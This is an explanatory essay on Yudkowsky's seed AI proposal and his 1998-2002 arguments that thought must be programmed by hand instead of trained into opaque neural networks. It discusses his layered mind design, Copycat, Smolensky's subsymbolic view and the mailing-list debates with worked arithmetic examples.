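# Seed AI: designing a mind that programmers can inspect, or training an opaque network

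## Where the idea of seed AI came from, and the two schools it rejected

A seed AI is a proposed program that starts below human ability, understands its own source code and architecture, and repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was then eighteen, proposed a first design for one in September 1998. Most AI researchers at the time belonged to a school that wrote explicit rules for handling symbols or to one that trained networks of simple numerical units on examples. Yudkowsky rejected both. He held that programmers would have to find out what memory, abstraction and self-reflection consist of and then deliberately write them into the machine. The most capable systems of 2026 are instead trained networks, and their makers only partly understand how they work.

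### What a seed AI was meant to be

The usual definition of seed AI comes from a mailing-list argument. After Rob Harris dismissed talk of seed AI becoming a self-aware enemy of humanity, Yudkowsky (1999) replied as the inventor of the term in the post *Re: AI*. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code (the instructions that make up the program) and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the way its parts fit together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until the available hardware allows no more or it has become clever enough to create nanotechnology. The process requires self-awareness only in the sense that the program holds a working model of itself. Yudkowsky set aside the question of whether it would feel anything.

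"Understands" is a demanding requirement, since many ordinary programs alter code without understanding it. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, often makes the program faster without any representation of what it is for. When someone on the list asked what "understand" meant, Yudkowsky's post *Re: seed AI* only pointed to a section of his long design document. His *Singularity Analysis* (1998) is more helpful because it distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. An AI that does not understand its own architecture can do little more than speed up its existing procedures, while one that does can write itself new abilities. He expected the move from the first kind to the second to be the main bottleneck.

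The existing program closest to a seed AI was Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which applied rules of thumb to problems and could also revise those rules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the best seed AI so far and cited its work in game-playing and circuit design. But Eurisko could not program itself for a new subject area, which the definition of seed AI requires. Yudkowsky later conceded that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps a little exaggerated.

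Yudkowsky wanted to start with a weak mind partly because he thought a complete one would be too complex for any one project with realistic funding to write. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a fuller reason by contrasting human design with evolution. Natural selection cannot plan, so each part of the brain had to be useful for some other reason before general intelligence could appear, and by then the parts were already very complex. A human designer can plan ahead, sketching all the necessary parts in crude form and making them fit together from the outset, to get a "complete but imbecilic mind". The designer can then use whatever intelligence that mind has to help build the rest.

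The idea of starting with a simple mind predates Yudkowsky's proposal. Hall (2007) recalls that Alan Turing proposed programming an imitation of a child's mind and educating it to adulthood, as an easier route than programming an adult mind directly. In Turing's scheme, a teacher raises the machine, whereas Yudkowsky's machine increasingly takes over the work of its own programmers.

Yudkowsky warned that even a primitive mind might need a tremendous amount of machinery. In the post *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort, self-improvement 10 per cent, and making the AI "Friendly", his word for benevolent in its goals, the last 10. By that estimate, the designers would still have to solve most of the problem of thought before the AI could improve itself.

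### Rules written by hand, weights set by training

Classical AI, also called symbolic AI, treats thinking as manipulating explicit symbols according to rules that people write. A rule for sorting e-mail might be "if the message mentions a prize and the sender is unknown, mark it as junk." Anyone can read the rule, see why the program marked a given message, and correct the rule.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that when no rule fits a case, the programmer adds another. This works well on small problems. But as the number of rules grows, each new one is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways, and real cases keep turning up that match no rule exactly.

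Connectionism puts numbers where the written rule was. Take the same two facts about a message, x₁ for the prize and x₂ for the unknown sender, and record each as 1 for yes or 0 for no. A single unit multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the weights start at 0.2 and 0.3. A message that has both features and that a person has labelled as junk should score 1, but the unit gives it 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Training then changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, say a fifth, multiplied by that weight's input. Both weights rise by 0.1, and the same message now scores 0.7. After thousands of labelled messages, the weights settle at values that sort most mail correctly, although nobody has written a rule.

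A neural network joins many such units, commonly in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Each unit typically adds up its evidence and applies a threshold, so it responds strongly or hardly at all. The units between the first and last layers are called hidden units, and they make the network opaque. A reader can understand a unit with two weights and two named inputs. Hidden units are harder to understand because training compares only the network's final output with the right answer. As Smolensky observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, hidden units are never "told" what their values should be. They come to do some job that reduces the error, but no one assigns or records that job. One concept may be spread over many units, each of which may take part in many concepts.

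The makers of a network can print every weight it contains. The network is "opaque" because they lack a translation from those numbers into statements such as "this part recognises prizes".

### How the dispute stood

Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on a well-known critique of early neural networks, described the two schools in *One AI or Many?* as sister sciences that both came from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. One school modelled intelligence with idealised neurons and the other with computer programs.

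By 1990 each school could point to what the other did badly. Minsky credited symbolic programs with reasoning towards goals, parsing sentences and analysing causes, but faulted them for rigidity. Robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but could not help with ordinary housework, because homes lack a factory's steady conditions. Networks were good at recognising patterns, grouping similar things and retrieving knowledge from partial cues. But he thought they lacked the short-term memory to set one partial result aside while working on another, so they could not explore a tree of alternatives or handle phrases nested inside phrases.

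Minsky thought opacity was the most serious limitation of uniform networks. If knowledge is scattered across numerical weights, other parts of a mind cannot pick out pieces of it to reason about or reuse, and a learner cannot easily tell which piece deserves credit for a success. He therefore expected uniform networks to stop improving beyond a certain size, though he conceded that this size might be large enough for practical purposes. He also conceded that one huge net could in principle learn everything by itself, since evolution had produced the human brain through something like a single great learning search. He put the idea aside because of "the unthinkable scale of that billion year venture".

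He thought that asking which school was best was "simply a wrong question". He proposed combining the two schools in a mind of many specialised parts, some symbolic and some made of networks, with further parts to manage them.

Yudkowsky's position is closer to Minsky's essay than his dismissal of both schools suggests. Minsky complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, from the fewest possible assumptions. Twelve years later Yudkowsky called the same habit "physics envy" and, like Minsky, argued for many interdependent parts. They differed over what the designer could leave to training. Minsky imagined engineers who arrange learning machines, specify what each should learn, and worry less about what happens inside them. Yudkowsky's 1998 post *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* described neural networks as a last resort in his design.

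Specialists had not settled the matter by then either. In August 1998 Dave Touretzky asked a mailing list of connectionist researchers whether the attempt to make networks process symbols was dead. Blank, Coltheart and colleagues published the resulting debate in *Connectionist Symbol Processing*.

### The exchange of September 1998

A similar argument began a few weeks later among technology enthusiasts on another mailing list. The philosopher Max More started it by saying that he accepted human-level AI would come but did not see why drastically superhuman AI should follow at once. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of a self-improving program that were relevant to the question, but the list grew too long for a reply. On 7 September 1998, in the post *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, he announced the resulting document, which was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished.

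Two days later, Emmanuel Charpentier objected in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that the brain, human or animal, is the only design that has ever produced intelligence. Charpentier described the brain as a neural network, or more exactly an "associative net", in which everything a person knows and is consists of associations. Charpentier doubted that anyone could find a truly different architecture. Even a system of written rules would be an associative net, Charpentier argued, since a rule associates premises with a conclusion. And because such nets make mistakes and forget, Yudkowsky should not expect an AI to have the perfect memory and faultless execution he had promised.

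The appeal to the brain is persuasive because the brain works. The step about rules is weaker, because if any link between a premise and a conclusion counts as an association, then "associative net" covers nearly every program ever written and gives no reason to prefer a neural network.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that his AI would use neither neural nets nor rule-based systems as its foundation. He answered the argument from the brain's long evolution by saying that fish are also the result of billions of years of evolution, and a nuclear submarine outmatches them. The comparison shows that a natural design need not be the only one or the best, but not that anyone knew how to build a better mind. On the same day, another member asked whether he meant to evolve a mind by trial and error. Yudkowsky said no, and that someone had to think until he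 understood what the brain does and how, and then deliberately program it.

Charpentier still maintained on 11 September that if you add more layers and connections to a network, "you can code just about anything". By 14 September, Charpentier was predicting that memory, analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge as artificial networks became more complex. Within hours, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that both schools were "flat wrong": "Thought has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK."

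Yudkowsky explained why his design was not classical AI under another name. Its high-level thinking could cope with conflicting and missing information, as a person can. It would use rigid, fast procedures only for jobs such as arithmetic or chess, as a person uses a pocket calculator, whereas classical AI held that thought itself consists of symbols and rules. But in both approaches people analyse an ability and write it down as a program, so Yudkowsky's break with connectionism went much deeper than his break with the symbolic school.

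### The texts

Yudkowsky reworked the design for several years. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Timelines) dates the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* to 18 May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) introduced it in the post *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." That July he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build such a system.

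*General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a document the length of a short book, followed in May 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design goals that would keep the resulting mind benevolent, came out in June. Yudkowsky circulated *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* in April 2002. It divides the mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation, and was published in 2007 in the collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. This account of the position is based on the mailing-list posts and the later papers, in which Yudkowsky summarised and quoted the first long document.

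None of this work produced a working seed AI. The institute began developing Flare, a programming language for the project, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. A later reading list on the forum LessWrong, *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, describes everything Yudkowsky wrote about AI before 2006 as obsolete.

### Four claims in one position

The demand that people program thought by hand contains four claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

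The claim that higher-level cognition can be designed is about what is possible, so one working program with deliberately written memory, analogy and self-reflection would establish it. The lack of such a program is only weak evidence against it.

The claim that higher-level cognition must be designed is far bolder, because it rules out every other route. On 11 September 1998, Yudkowsky insisted that memory, abstract thought and reflexive reasoning "will not emerge spontaneously". A single network that acquired those abilities through training would refute the claim.

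The claim that built-in concepts help is a claim about learning, and people can accept it to different degrees. In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed that programmers first write a few concepts themselves, such as "three billiard balls", and later delete one to see whether the AI could form it again unaided. Someone who believes in training can accept that starting with some built-in concepts is useful. Minsky expected future systems to use both huge stores of ready-made common sense and learning machines that began with no knowledge.

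The requirement that designers be able to see inside a mind concerns what people can do with the mind once they have it. In 1998, Yudkowsky wanted designers to be able to see inside so that they could improve it. He thought designing a new mind would be easier than untangling an evolved one. Unless engineers untangled an evolved mind, they could add attachments to it but could not make basic changes. A network might learn to remember, plan and draw analogies without a designer's help, and its makers might still be unable to make basic changes to it.

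## How the designed mind was meant to work, level by level

In 1998 Yudkowsky divided the mind into modules that work side by side, each with its own subject. By 2002 he had arranged it in levels, so that thoughts depend on concepts, concepts on something like senses, and senses on code. Both versions describe what programmers would have to write, so we can ask whether they could have written it.

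### Modules joined by a shared world-model

The 1998 design starts from "domain modules", or "domdules". A module's subject would be causality, similarity or reflexivity (the system's perception of its own workings), never topics like cars or the French Revolution. Yudkowsky said the modules held codelets, which are small working pieces of program, not stores of facts. He was replying to Matt Gingell, another member of the mailing list, who had skimmed the document in 1999 and saw modules full of specialist knowledge with a central world-model between them, a traditional arrangement in classical AI.

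Yudkowsky based his idea of a module on vision research. The neuroscientist David Marr had described sight as a series of ordered stages that turn flat dots of light into a three-dimensional model, and Yudkowsky credited Marr with inventing domain modules in advance. He wanted the same for computer code, a "codic cortex" that would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives objects. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that the analogy was exact. The module would pick out a program's low-level features, then its mid-level and high-level ones. It would do no high-level thinking, such as turning a goal into a design.

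Charpentier had objected that joining a drafting program to one that reads printed characters does not produce the beginnings of an AI. Yudkowsky agreed, unless the two modules shared symbols that applied in both and mental pictures with parts in both. A symbol for "corner", for example, would have to apply to the corner of a wall in the drafting module and the corner of a letter L in the reading module. The world-model is the sum of all these interrelated contents and is not located in any single part of the system. Yudkowsky thought the core architecture made up 80 per cent of the challenge, and that the most creative part was inventing the symbols, the reflexivity and the means of keeping the modules' contents consistent with one another.

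In a post of December 1998, Yudkowsky described where symbols might come from. A module analyses a set of experiences, finds the quality they share and extracts it as a "symbol core", so at least one module has to analyse other modules. The system also keeps "reflexive traces", records of its own reasoning, so that it can learn which of its methods work. If a chess player moves a rook and the game then goes badly, the player needs a record of how they chose the move to tell whether the fault was in the move or in the way they chose it. Yudkowsky also doubted that a system without reflexivity could document its changes to itself well enough for people to understand them.

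A deliberate high level directs all this and calls on fast, simple algorithms when it needs them. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky imagined merging Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten him in 1997. The combined player wonders how to get a queen onto a certain square and loses awareness for a fraction of a second while the search examines a million moves. With closer integration, he would think directly of the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. Yudkowsky reckoned that a person's neurons could multiply two twenty-digit numbers within a second, but people can't use them that way because they lack this kind of access to their own hardware.

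### Five levels and one light bulb

By 2002 the modules had become one of five levels. Code is the lowest level. Sensory modalities are above it and extract features from raw data. The third level is concepts, which the system learns from experience and stores. Thoughts are temporary structures of concepts, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that solves a problem.

Yudkowsky introduces the levels by asking the reader to picture, at once and without reasoning, a triangular light bulb. He himself saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. Other people may see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. The image took him less than a second, and he tried to reconstruct what must have happened in that time:

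1. Something applied "triangular" to "light bulb", and not the other way round. It also selected the shape of a triangle and ignored the colour and thickness of its lines.
2. A conflict arose, because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. "Pyramid", a neighbouring concept, took the place of "triangle". Yudkowsky guessed that the mind had tried several neighbours in parallel and kept the best fit.
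3. A second conflict arose, because a glass pyramid has sharp edges and sharp glass cuts people. The knowledge that bulbs are glass had come along with the concept "light bulb". The edges became round, and the image stayed stable.

He offered this as an illustration and said it was not evidence for the theory, because people can observe very little of the process in themselves. The example shows how much work a two-word phrase requires.

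**Code.** This level should contain no knowledge of particular things, such as light bulbs. Yudkowsky warned that good programmers are especially likely to put it there, because they are trained to translate their own thoughts about a problem into instructions. They then produce a program for that one problem rather than a mind that can solve it. He also conceded that neural networks tolerate small errors better than ordinary programs do. Flipping one random bit often crashes an ordinary program, while a similar disturbance in a network usually makes its output only a little worse. This tolerance helps make networks easy to train, and the designers of a seed AI would have to provide it some other way.

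**Sensory modalities.** A modality's main job is to perceive a thing as the same when conditions change. A chess pawn tipped to one side sends a different pattern to the eye but still looks like the same pawn. Yudkowsky took another example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural daylight varies along three dimensions, so three kinds of colour receptor are just enough to correct for the light and see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Three are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because their colours vary along five to seven dimensions. For a codic modality, the equivalent test would be to recognise two differently written programs for the Fibonacci sequence as the same algorithm.

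The modality also has to run in reverse, using "feature controllers" that take a high-level instruction such as "pyramid" and produce the surfaces and edges of a mental image. Yudkowsky's theory required these controllers, but the neuroscience of the time only allowed for them. The brain has many nerve fibres running back from the visual cortex towards the eye's input, but he acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for them.

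**Concepts.** Each concept is built around a "kernel", a pattern that the system abstracts from experience. The system must use the same kernel both to recognise and to imagine. For example, it uses the kernel for "red" to detect a red apple and to turn an imagined lemon red.

**Thoughts.** In the example, the thought is the structure in which "triangular" modifies "light bulb". The system builds it for the occasion and then discards it. Thoughts also carry a record of what they depend on. Suppose a system is 50 per cent confident that an object is blue, and 50 per cent confident that blue objects are large. If the two beliefs are independent, the chance that both hold is

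0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

But if both beliefs follow from a single report that is 50 per cent certain, they are either both true or both false, and the confidence that the object is large should be 0.5. A system can tell these cases apart only if it has kept track of where its beliefs came from.

**Deliberation.** Picturing the pyramid takes one thought. Working out how a factory might manufacture it takes many, arranged so that each serves the goal.

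The following table compares what a programmer could inspect in such a system with the nearest equivalent in a neural network.

| Level | What a programmer could inspect | Nearest counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every instruction and data structure | The training program and the arithmetic of the units, which people also write |
| Sensory modalities | Each layer of feature detectors and its report on an image | Layers near the input, whose units come to respond to simple features during training |
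| Concepts | The kernel, the experiences behind it and its links to other concepts | A pattern across many units, which researchers have to find |
| Thoughts | Which concept modifies which, the resulting image and the beliefs behind it | The activity of the units while the network handles one input |
| Deliberation | The order of the thoughts and the goal they serve | Successive steps of computation, including any working that a language model writes out |

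The middle column describes a plan, since nobody had such a system to inspect. The plan is also more modest than it may seem, because the designers would write the machinery that forms concepts and would know a kernel's format, but the system would fill in most of the contents from its own experience. Yudkowsky even thought that an AI developer's most important skill was "knowing what *not* to program". In the later design, the 1998 slogan that people must program thought by hand applies to the machinery of thought and much less to the system's knowledge.

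### The mistake of working with bare tokens

Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that if he had to name the single mistake that had done AI the most harm, it would be "implementing a process too close to the token level". A token is a bare label in a program, such as LIGHTBULB. Classical programs often link tokens in a "semantic network", with LIGHTBULB connected to GLASS and GLASS to FRAGILE. People who read the labels understand them, but the program has only the links. Yudkowsky pointed out that if someone replaced every label with a random name, nobody could work out whether G0025 had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". Such a program could store the phrase "triangular light bulb", but it would have no shape to alter or glass edge to round off.

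He explained the mistake with arithmetic. Computers commonly store a whole number as a row of 32 bits, each either one or zero, which gives 2³² possible numbers. The number of pairs that someone might want to add is

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

If a research team did not know how addition works and treated each number as a label without parts, it would have to enter about eighteen billion billion separate facts, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven".

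An adding circuit uses the parts to work from right to left, taking three bits at a time: one from each number and one carried from the previous column. It writes a one if an odd number of the bits are ones, and carries a one if at least two are. In bits, 21 is 010101 and 16 is 010000. The only column with two ones is the fifth from the right, so the circuit writes a zero there and carries a one into the sixth. The result is 100101, which is 37. Three bits have only eight combinations, and those eight cases are enough for every sum in the team's table.

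Yudkowsky suspected that AI's trouble with common sense often had the same cause. A programmer enters the fact that anyone who has gone from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C, and then has to keep adding facts about journeys indefinitely. A system with a visual modality could picture the path and read off such facts as it needed them. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, because a mistake that would ruin a project on addition might not be the one that held back AI. He also thought a semantic network was worse than a table of sums, because someone could recover the missing rules from regularities in the table, while the network lacks the sensory experience that would give its labels meaning.

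In 2007 he turned the example into a parable, *Artificial Addition*. Its characters can add by instinct but do not know how they do it. Their calculators look up sums in tables that experts have typed in. The tables only cover numbers up to one hundred, so two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. One expert wants to add more facts, another wants a machine that can read sums on the Web, and others hope that evolution, brain scans or faster computers will solve the problem. One proposes a neural network that would learn to add without its makers ever understanding how. None of them tries to find out what addition is, and the parable's moral is that clever ways of working around one's own ignorance fail.

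The parable is persuasive partly because the reader already knows the answer. Addition has a short and complete set of rules. The dispute was over whether analogy or abstraction has similar rules, and a story about addition cannot settle that. Addition is also an odd example for Yudkowsky to choose, since he had argued in 2002 that intelligence has no single simple principle behind it. Researchers have successfully trained networks to add, which was one of the proposals he mocked. His point about representation is still a good one, because a system that treats numbers as labels without parts will need an endless supply of facts. That counts against semantic networks, but not against neural networks, which spread a concept over many numerical parts.

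### Copycat, or analogy written by hand

In September 1998, Charpentier asked, "How do you program analogy?" Yudkowsky answered with Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters. In one puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the program must decide what *ace* should change to.

Copycat looks for relations inside each string and between the strings. It can form a bond between neighbouring letters, such as a and b, because one follows the other in the alphabet. It can gather bonded letters into a group and describe a letter by its position, so that c is the rightmost letter of *abc*. The change from *abc* to *abd* then becomes "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". To apply this rule to *ace*, the program pairs its letters one to one with those of *abc*, favouring pairings that leave no letter out. The c corresponds to the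 e, whose successor is f, so the answer is *acf*. When an exact match is not available, Copycat can let one concept slip to a closely related one, much as "triangle" slipped to "pyramid" in the picture of the bulb.

Someone who notices that the letters of *ace* are two places apart might prefer *acg*. That answer depends on another relation, "two letters on". Copycat has a small set of built-in concepts and cannot learn new ones, so it can use that relation only if its programmers supplied it. Mitchell and Hofstadter had said plainly that they were not studying how concepts form, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002.

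Copycat is good evidence that people can break an ability into parts, program the parts and get answers that nobody wrote down in advance. It is much weaker evidence that this would work for a whole mind. An alphabet has 26 letters in a fixed order, and the programmers know beforehand which relations are likely to matter. In the light-bulb example, by contrast, the difficult part is knowing that shape is the relevant aspect of "triangular" and that pyramids are closely related to triangles.

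### Whether the mind has a clean high level

The plan to program higher-level thought assumes that such thought has its own structure, which people can discover and write down without copying the brain's wiring. Yudkowsky told Charpentier that a brain need not be built on neurons "any more than a spreadsheet is built on silicon atoms". But programmers gave the spreadsheet a clean high-level structure before any chip ran it, and nobody designed the brain that way, so the comparison supports his case less than it appears to.

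Charpentier replied that there is no definite set of high-level functions to discover. Psychologists' descriptions never account for everything people do. Someone who once burned a hand may see a fire, remember the pain, imagine their whole body burning and feel afraid. Charpentier thought no single function covered all this. Some people type without thinking, while others have to think about every key. If practice can move an ability out of conscious thought, the line between the deliberate high level and the fast procedures beneath it is hard to fix in advance. Charpentier also predicted that the modules would contradict one another, as the rules in rule-based systems do.

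The last point is weaker, because Yudkowsky's design allowed for conflicting beliefs and estimated probabilities from them. But he did not really answer the objection about descriptions. Copycat shows that a description of one ability can be good enough to run in a very small world, but Charpentier's doubt was about the rest of the mind.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already made the doubt more precise. He distinguished a conceptual level, where people speak of bulbs and glass, from a subconceptual level, where a network represents each of those things by the activity of many units. The computation takes place on the lower level. Each connection acts as a soft constraint, a numerical push for or against some result, and the network arrives at a state that satisfies the constraints as well as it can. No rule operates inside the network, though it may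 appear to follow one at the conceptual level, and its behaviour will typically depart from that rule in some cases.

The junk-mail unit described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose training has given it weights of 0.5 for a prize, 0.4 for an unknown sender and −0.3 for a reply to one of the user's own messages, and that it marks a message as junk when the total is above 0.7. A prize from an unknown sender scores 0.9 and counts as junk. If the same message is a reply, it scores 0.6 and gets through. Strangers seldom send replies, so the rule "a prize from an unknown sender is junk" describes the unit very well. A programmer who copied that rule into a new program would still lose some genuine mail. The programmer could add the exception in this case, but with thousands of inputs there may be too many exceptions for anyone to list.

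Smolensky's argument is a stronger objection to classical AI than to Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky also believed that symbols must have finer parts. The 2002 paper calls the material inside a concept "symbolstuff", which plays much the same role as Smolensky's "subsymbols". They differed over where the finer parts come from. Training produces them in a connectionist network, whereas Yudkowsky wanted designers to work out a special format for them first. He doubted that human minds form concepts by training general-purpose networks. He also thought that only some properties of a higher level emerge from the level below, because evolution had shaped the higher levels directly as well.

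Smolensky also wrote that it was far from clear whether networks had the computational power for high-level tasks, and that serious obstacles stood in the way. He thought explicit rules were well suited to sharing knowledge between people. Laws and scientific theories have to be public, and different people, even those with little experience of the subject, have to be able to apply them with the same result. In his view, this is no reason to think that a single mind runs on rules.

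Jim Fehlinger, another reader of the design, raised the question again in April 2001. He could not tell whether the revised *Coding a Transhuman AI* treated language as the material of intelligence or as a by-product. Yudkowsky replied that if the question was whether the design was symbolic or connectionist, the answer was "a resounding 'No'". He gave the example of the phrase "green hotdog", in which the concept "hotdog" acts first and "green" then modifies it, producing a picture of a green hotdog in the visual cortex. Most of the representation is in that picture, which classical AI lacks.

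Fehlinger thought the scheme was too static and too close to the mistake about tokens that Yudkowsky had condemned. He quoted *Going Inside*, a book on the brain by the science writer John McCrone. In McCrone's account, a neuron or brain region reaches a meaningful state only after activity across the whole brain has settled, so each part comes to reflect the rest. If that is right, engineers may be unable to finish the senses, test them and then add concepts on top, because the senses' output depends partly on the concepts.

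Yudkowsky replied that the design was hardly static, since it had four layers of behaviour above the code, with some phenomena emergent and others deliberate. But McCrone's point was about how strongly the layers affect one another, and the number of layers does not answer it. Yudkowsky also accused both schools of trying to explain the whole mind with the small part they understood. He believed that a mind needs many major tricks, and that if it needed another layer, he would deal with that. This is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any failure could be blamed on a missing layer.

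The 2002 paper comes closer to an answer. In it, the levels affect one another, because concepts send instructions down through the features of an image and conflicts pass back up. Yudkowsky still wanted the process to move through the layers in order, with each conflict resolved where it arose or passed to the level above. He contrasted this with methods that repeatedly adjust the whole system until it reaches the best overall state. Those methods are closer to McCrone's picture of the brain.

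### How much of it a programmer could have built

Some parts of the 2002 design are specific enough to program. Yudkowsky describes a game in which an AI must choose the objects that open a lock, which are always red. The system records the colour of each successful key as a point in a three-dimensional colour space and detects that the points form a cluster. Its kernel for "red" consists of the cluster's centre and a measure of its spread, and an object is red to the degree that its colour is near the centre. To imagine something red, the system sends the central colour to the feature controller. A programmer could have written the recognition part in 2002 without much trouble.

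The imagining half is harder. If the system paints every point of an imagined lemon the same red, the shading and texture disappear, leaving only a lemon-shaped red patch. The instruction has to change only the surface's colour, so the modality must already represent surfaces. The method also fails for any concept that depends on a relation between two features. Yudkowsky called it "definitely not a complete conceptual system".

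He also gave a procedure for "five". The system recalls a group of five things and pairs each one with a member of a new group. If nothing is left over in either group, the new group is also five. Requiring at least one leftover in the new group gives "more than five", so the system can make one concept from another by changing a step. Copycat already had the pairing operations, although it used them for analogies and had its own built-in way of counting. This procedure, too, was ready to program, at least for a system that could already pick out separate objects.

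Yudkowsky listed requirements for concepts in general but had no solution. A kernel must both recognise things and alter mental images. It must have enough internal structure for "triangular" to contribute only its shape. The system must also be able to learn it from experience with a practical amount of computing. The triangular light bulb needs all three. He expected each requirement to be a serious challenge, and thought that meeting them together would multiply the difficulties rather than add them. He was also unsure how a computer could compare each mental image with a large store of concepts, which he thought might take more computing than any other process in the system. For the codic modality he had a good test, the two Fibonacci programs, but he did not say which features would pass it.

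The parts that set the design apart from earlier AI were still missing. Programmers in 2002 could write code, simulate billiard balls and detect clusters of colours, but they had no format for concepts that could combine as "triangular" and "light bulb" do, and no module that could understand a program. In 1999 Gingell remarked that anyone who had written a program able to understand and improve itself in an open-ended way had already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed, replying that this was, "in a nutshell, the entire problem of seed AI."

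## Why thinking abilities were said to need a designer

Yudkowsky had already ruled out relying on a large network to develop any missing parts of a seed AI that nobody could write. In September 1998, he told Charpentier that memory, abstract thought and reflexive reasoning "will not emerge spontaneously", though he allowed that some very basic aspects of them might be implicit in every module.

He defended this view with several arguments over the next nine years. Most of them work against some opposing view, but not always against the view that a network will acquire these abilities through training.

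### Neurons and flatworms

Charpentier trusted neural networks because the brain is one. Yudkowsky answered that the patterns in memory and learning come from programs that use neurons for processing power. In a post of 10 September, he pointed out that flatworms have neural networks too, and nobody sees them doing anything complicated. If neurons were enough to explain abstract thought, flatworms would be capable of it.

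That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks neurons are enough. But Charpentier claimed that a network with many more layers and connections would do things that small ones could not, and a flatworm's network is small. Yudkowsky also warned that the properties of small artificial networks might not show up as high-level properties of the brain. By the same reasoning, the failings of small networks might not show up in large ones.

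He had a better reply to the claim that a big enough network can "code just about anything". His desktop computer could simulate a neural network, he said, but a program running on that network would still work by association. We learn little about the program a machine is running from knowing that the machine can imitate another one. Even if a large network could in principle hold a program for analogy, something would still have to put the program there.

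Yudkowsky also suspected that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, assembles sets of constraints, and he knew of no neural network that did anything similar. This was a poor example of a process that networks lack, since Smolensky had described networks ten years earlier as systems that satisfy many soft constraints at once.

### The odds of getting an eye

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described intelligence as a system of many parts that depend on one another. Someone without a heart is not a less efficient human but a dead one, and he thought much of the mind was like this. He illustrated the problem with a simplified eye. Suppose that an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene independently occurs in 20 per cent of a population. The chance that an animal is born with all five is

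0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

Yudkowsky argued that if the genes for a complex organ such as the eye varied independently, almost no animal would have a working organ, so nearly every member of a species must carry the whole set. He concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all humans share and pay less attention to the small differences that make one person cleverer than another. He was not trying to prove that eyes need a designer.

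The same arithmetic shows how natural selection gets round the odds. A crude retina is useful without a lens, because it tells light from dark, so its gene can spread to the whole population before any lens exists. Suppose that four of the five genes have spread in this way, each because it helped animals that already had the earlier ones. If the last gene occurs in 20 per cent of animals, the chance of a complete eye is

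1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 1 in 5

Selection can now favour the last gene until every animal has it. The calculation therefore counts against five parts arriving together by luck, but not against a process that keeps partial successes. Charpentier's posts are vague about which of these would give a network its abilities. If greater complexity alone was supposed to produce them, the odds are a serious objection.

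Yudkowsky knew that selection works by increments, and he argued for starting with a crude but complete mind because a designer can plan ahead. This is a reason to expect design to be faster. But by his own account evolution had to "stumble across" general intelligence, so it first appeared when nothing was aiming at it.

### Physics envy

In April 1999 a member of the mailing list said AI research would be a dead end until neuroscientists understood the brain. Yudkowsky replied with an unpublished fragment, "Waking Up from the Physicist's Dream". He wrote that physicists explain things by finding simpler elements underneath them, while programmers already know their elements, ones and zeroes, and must arrange them in very complicated patterns. He thought both schools of AI had copied the physicists by showing off an element, either a neural network or a system of symbols, and neglecting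 the patterns. "A proof that an explanation exists is not an explanation," he wrote, adding that nobody would try to produce a spreadsheet program this way.

By 2002 Yudkowsky was blaming a lack of progress on "physics envy", the habit of treating each new idea as a theory of all intelligence and dropping it when it failed to explain everything. Researchers hardly ever reused the self-modifying rules of thumb in Eurisko, for instance, although these might have been useful as a tool. The methods that spread were ones that work alone. A neural network can learn a task without a memory system or senses around it, so a project can adopt it immediately. Yudkowsky objected that "genericity is not the same as generality", meaning that a method people can apply to almost any problem is not the same thing as a mind that can deal with almost any problem.

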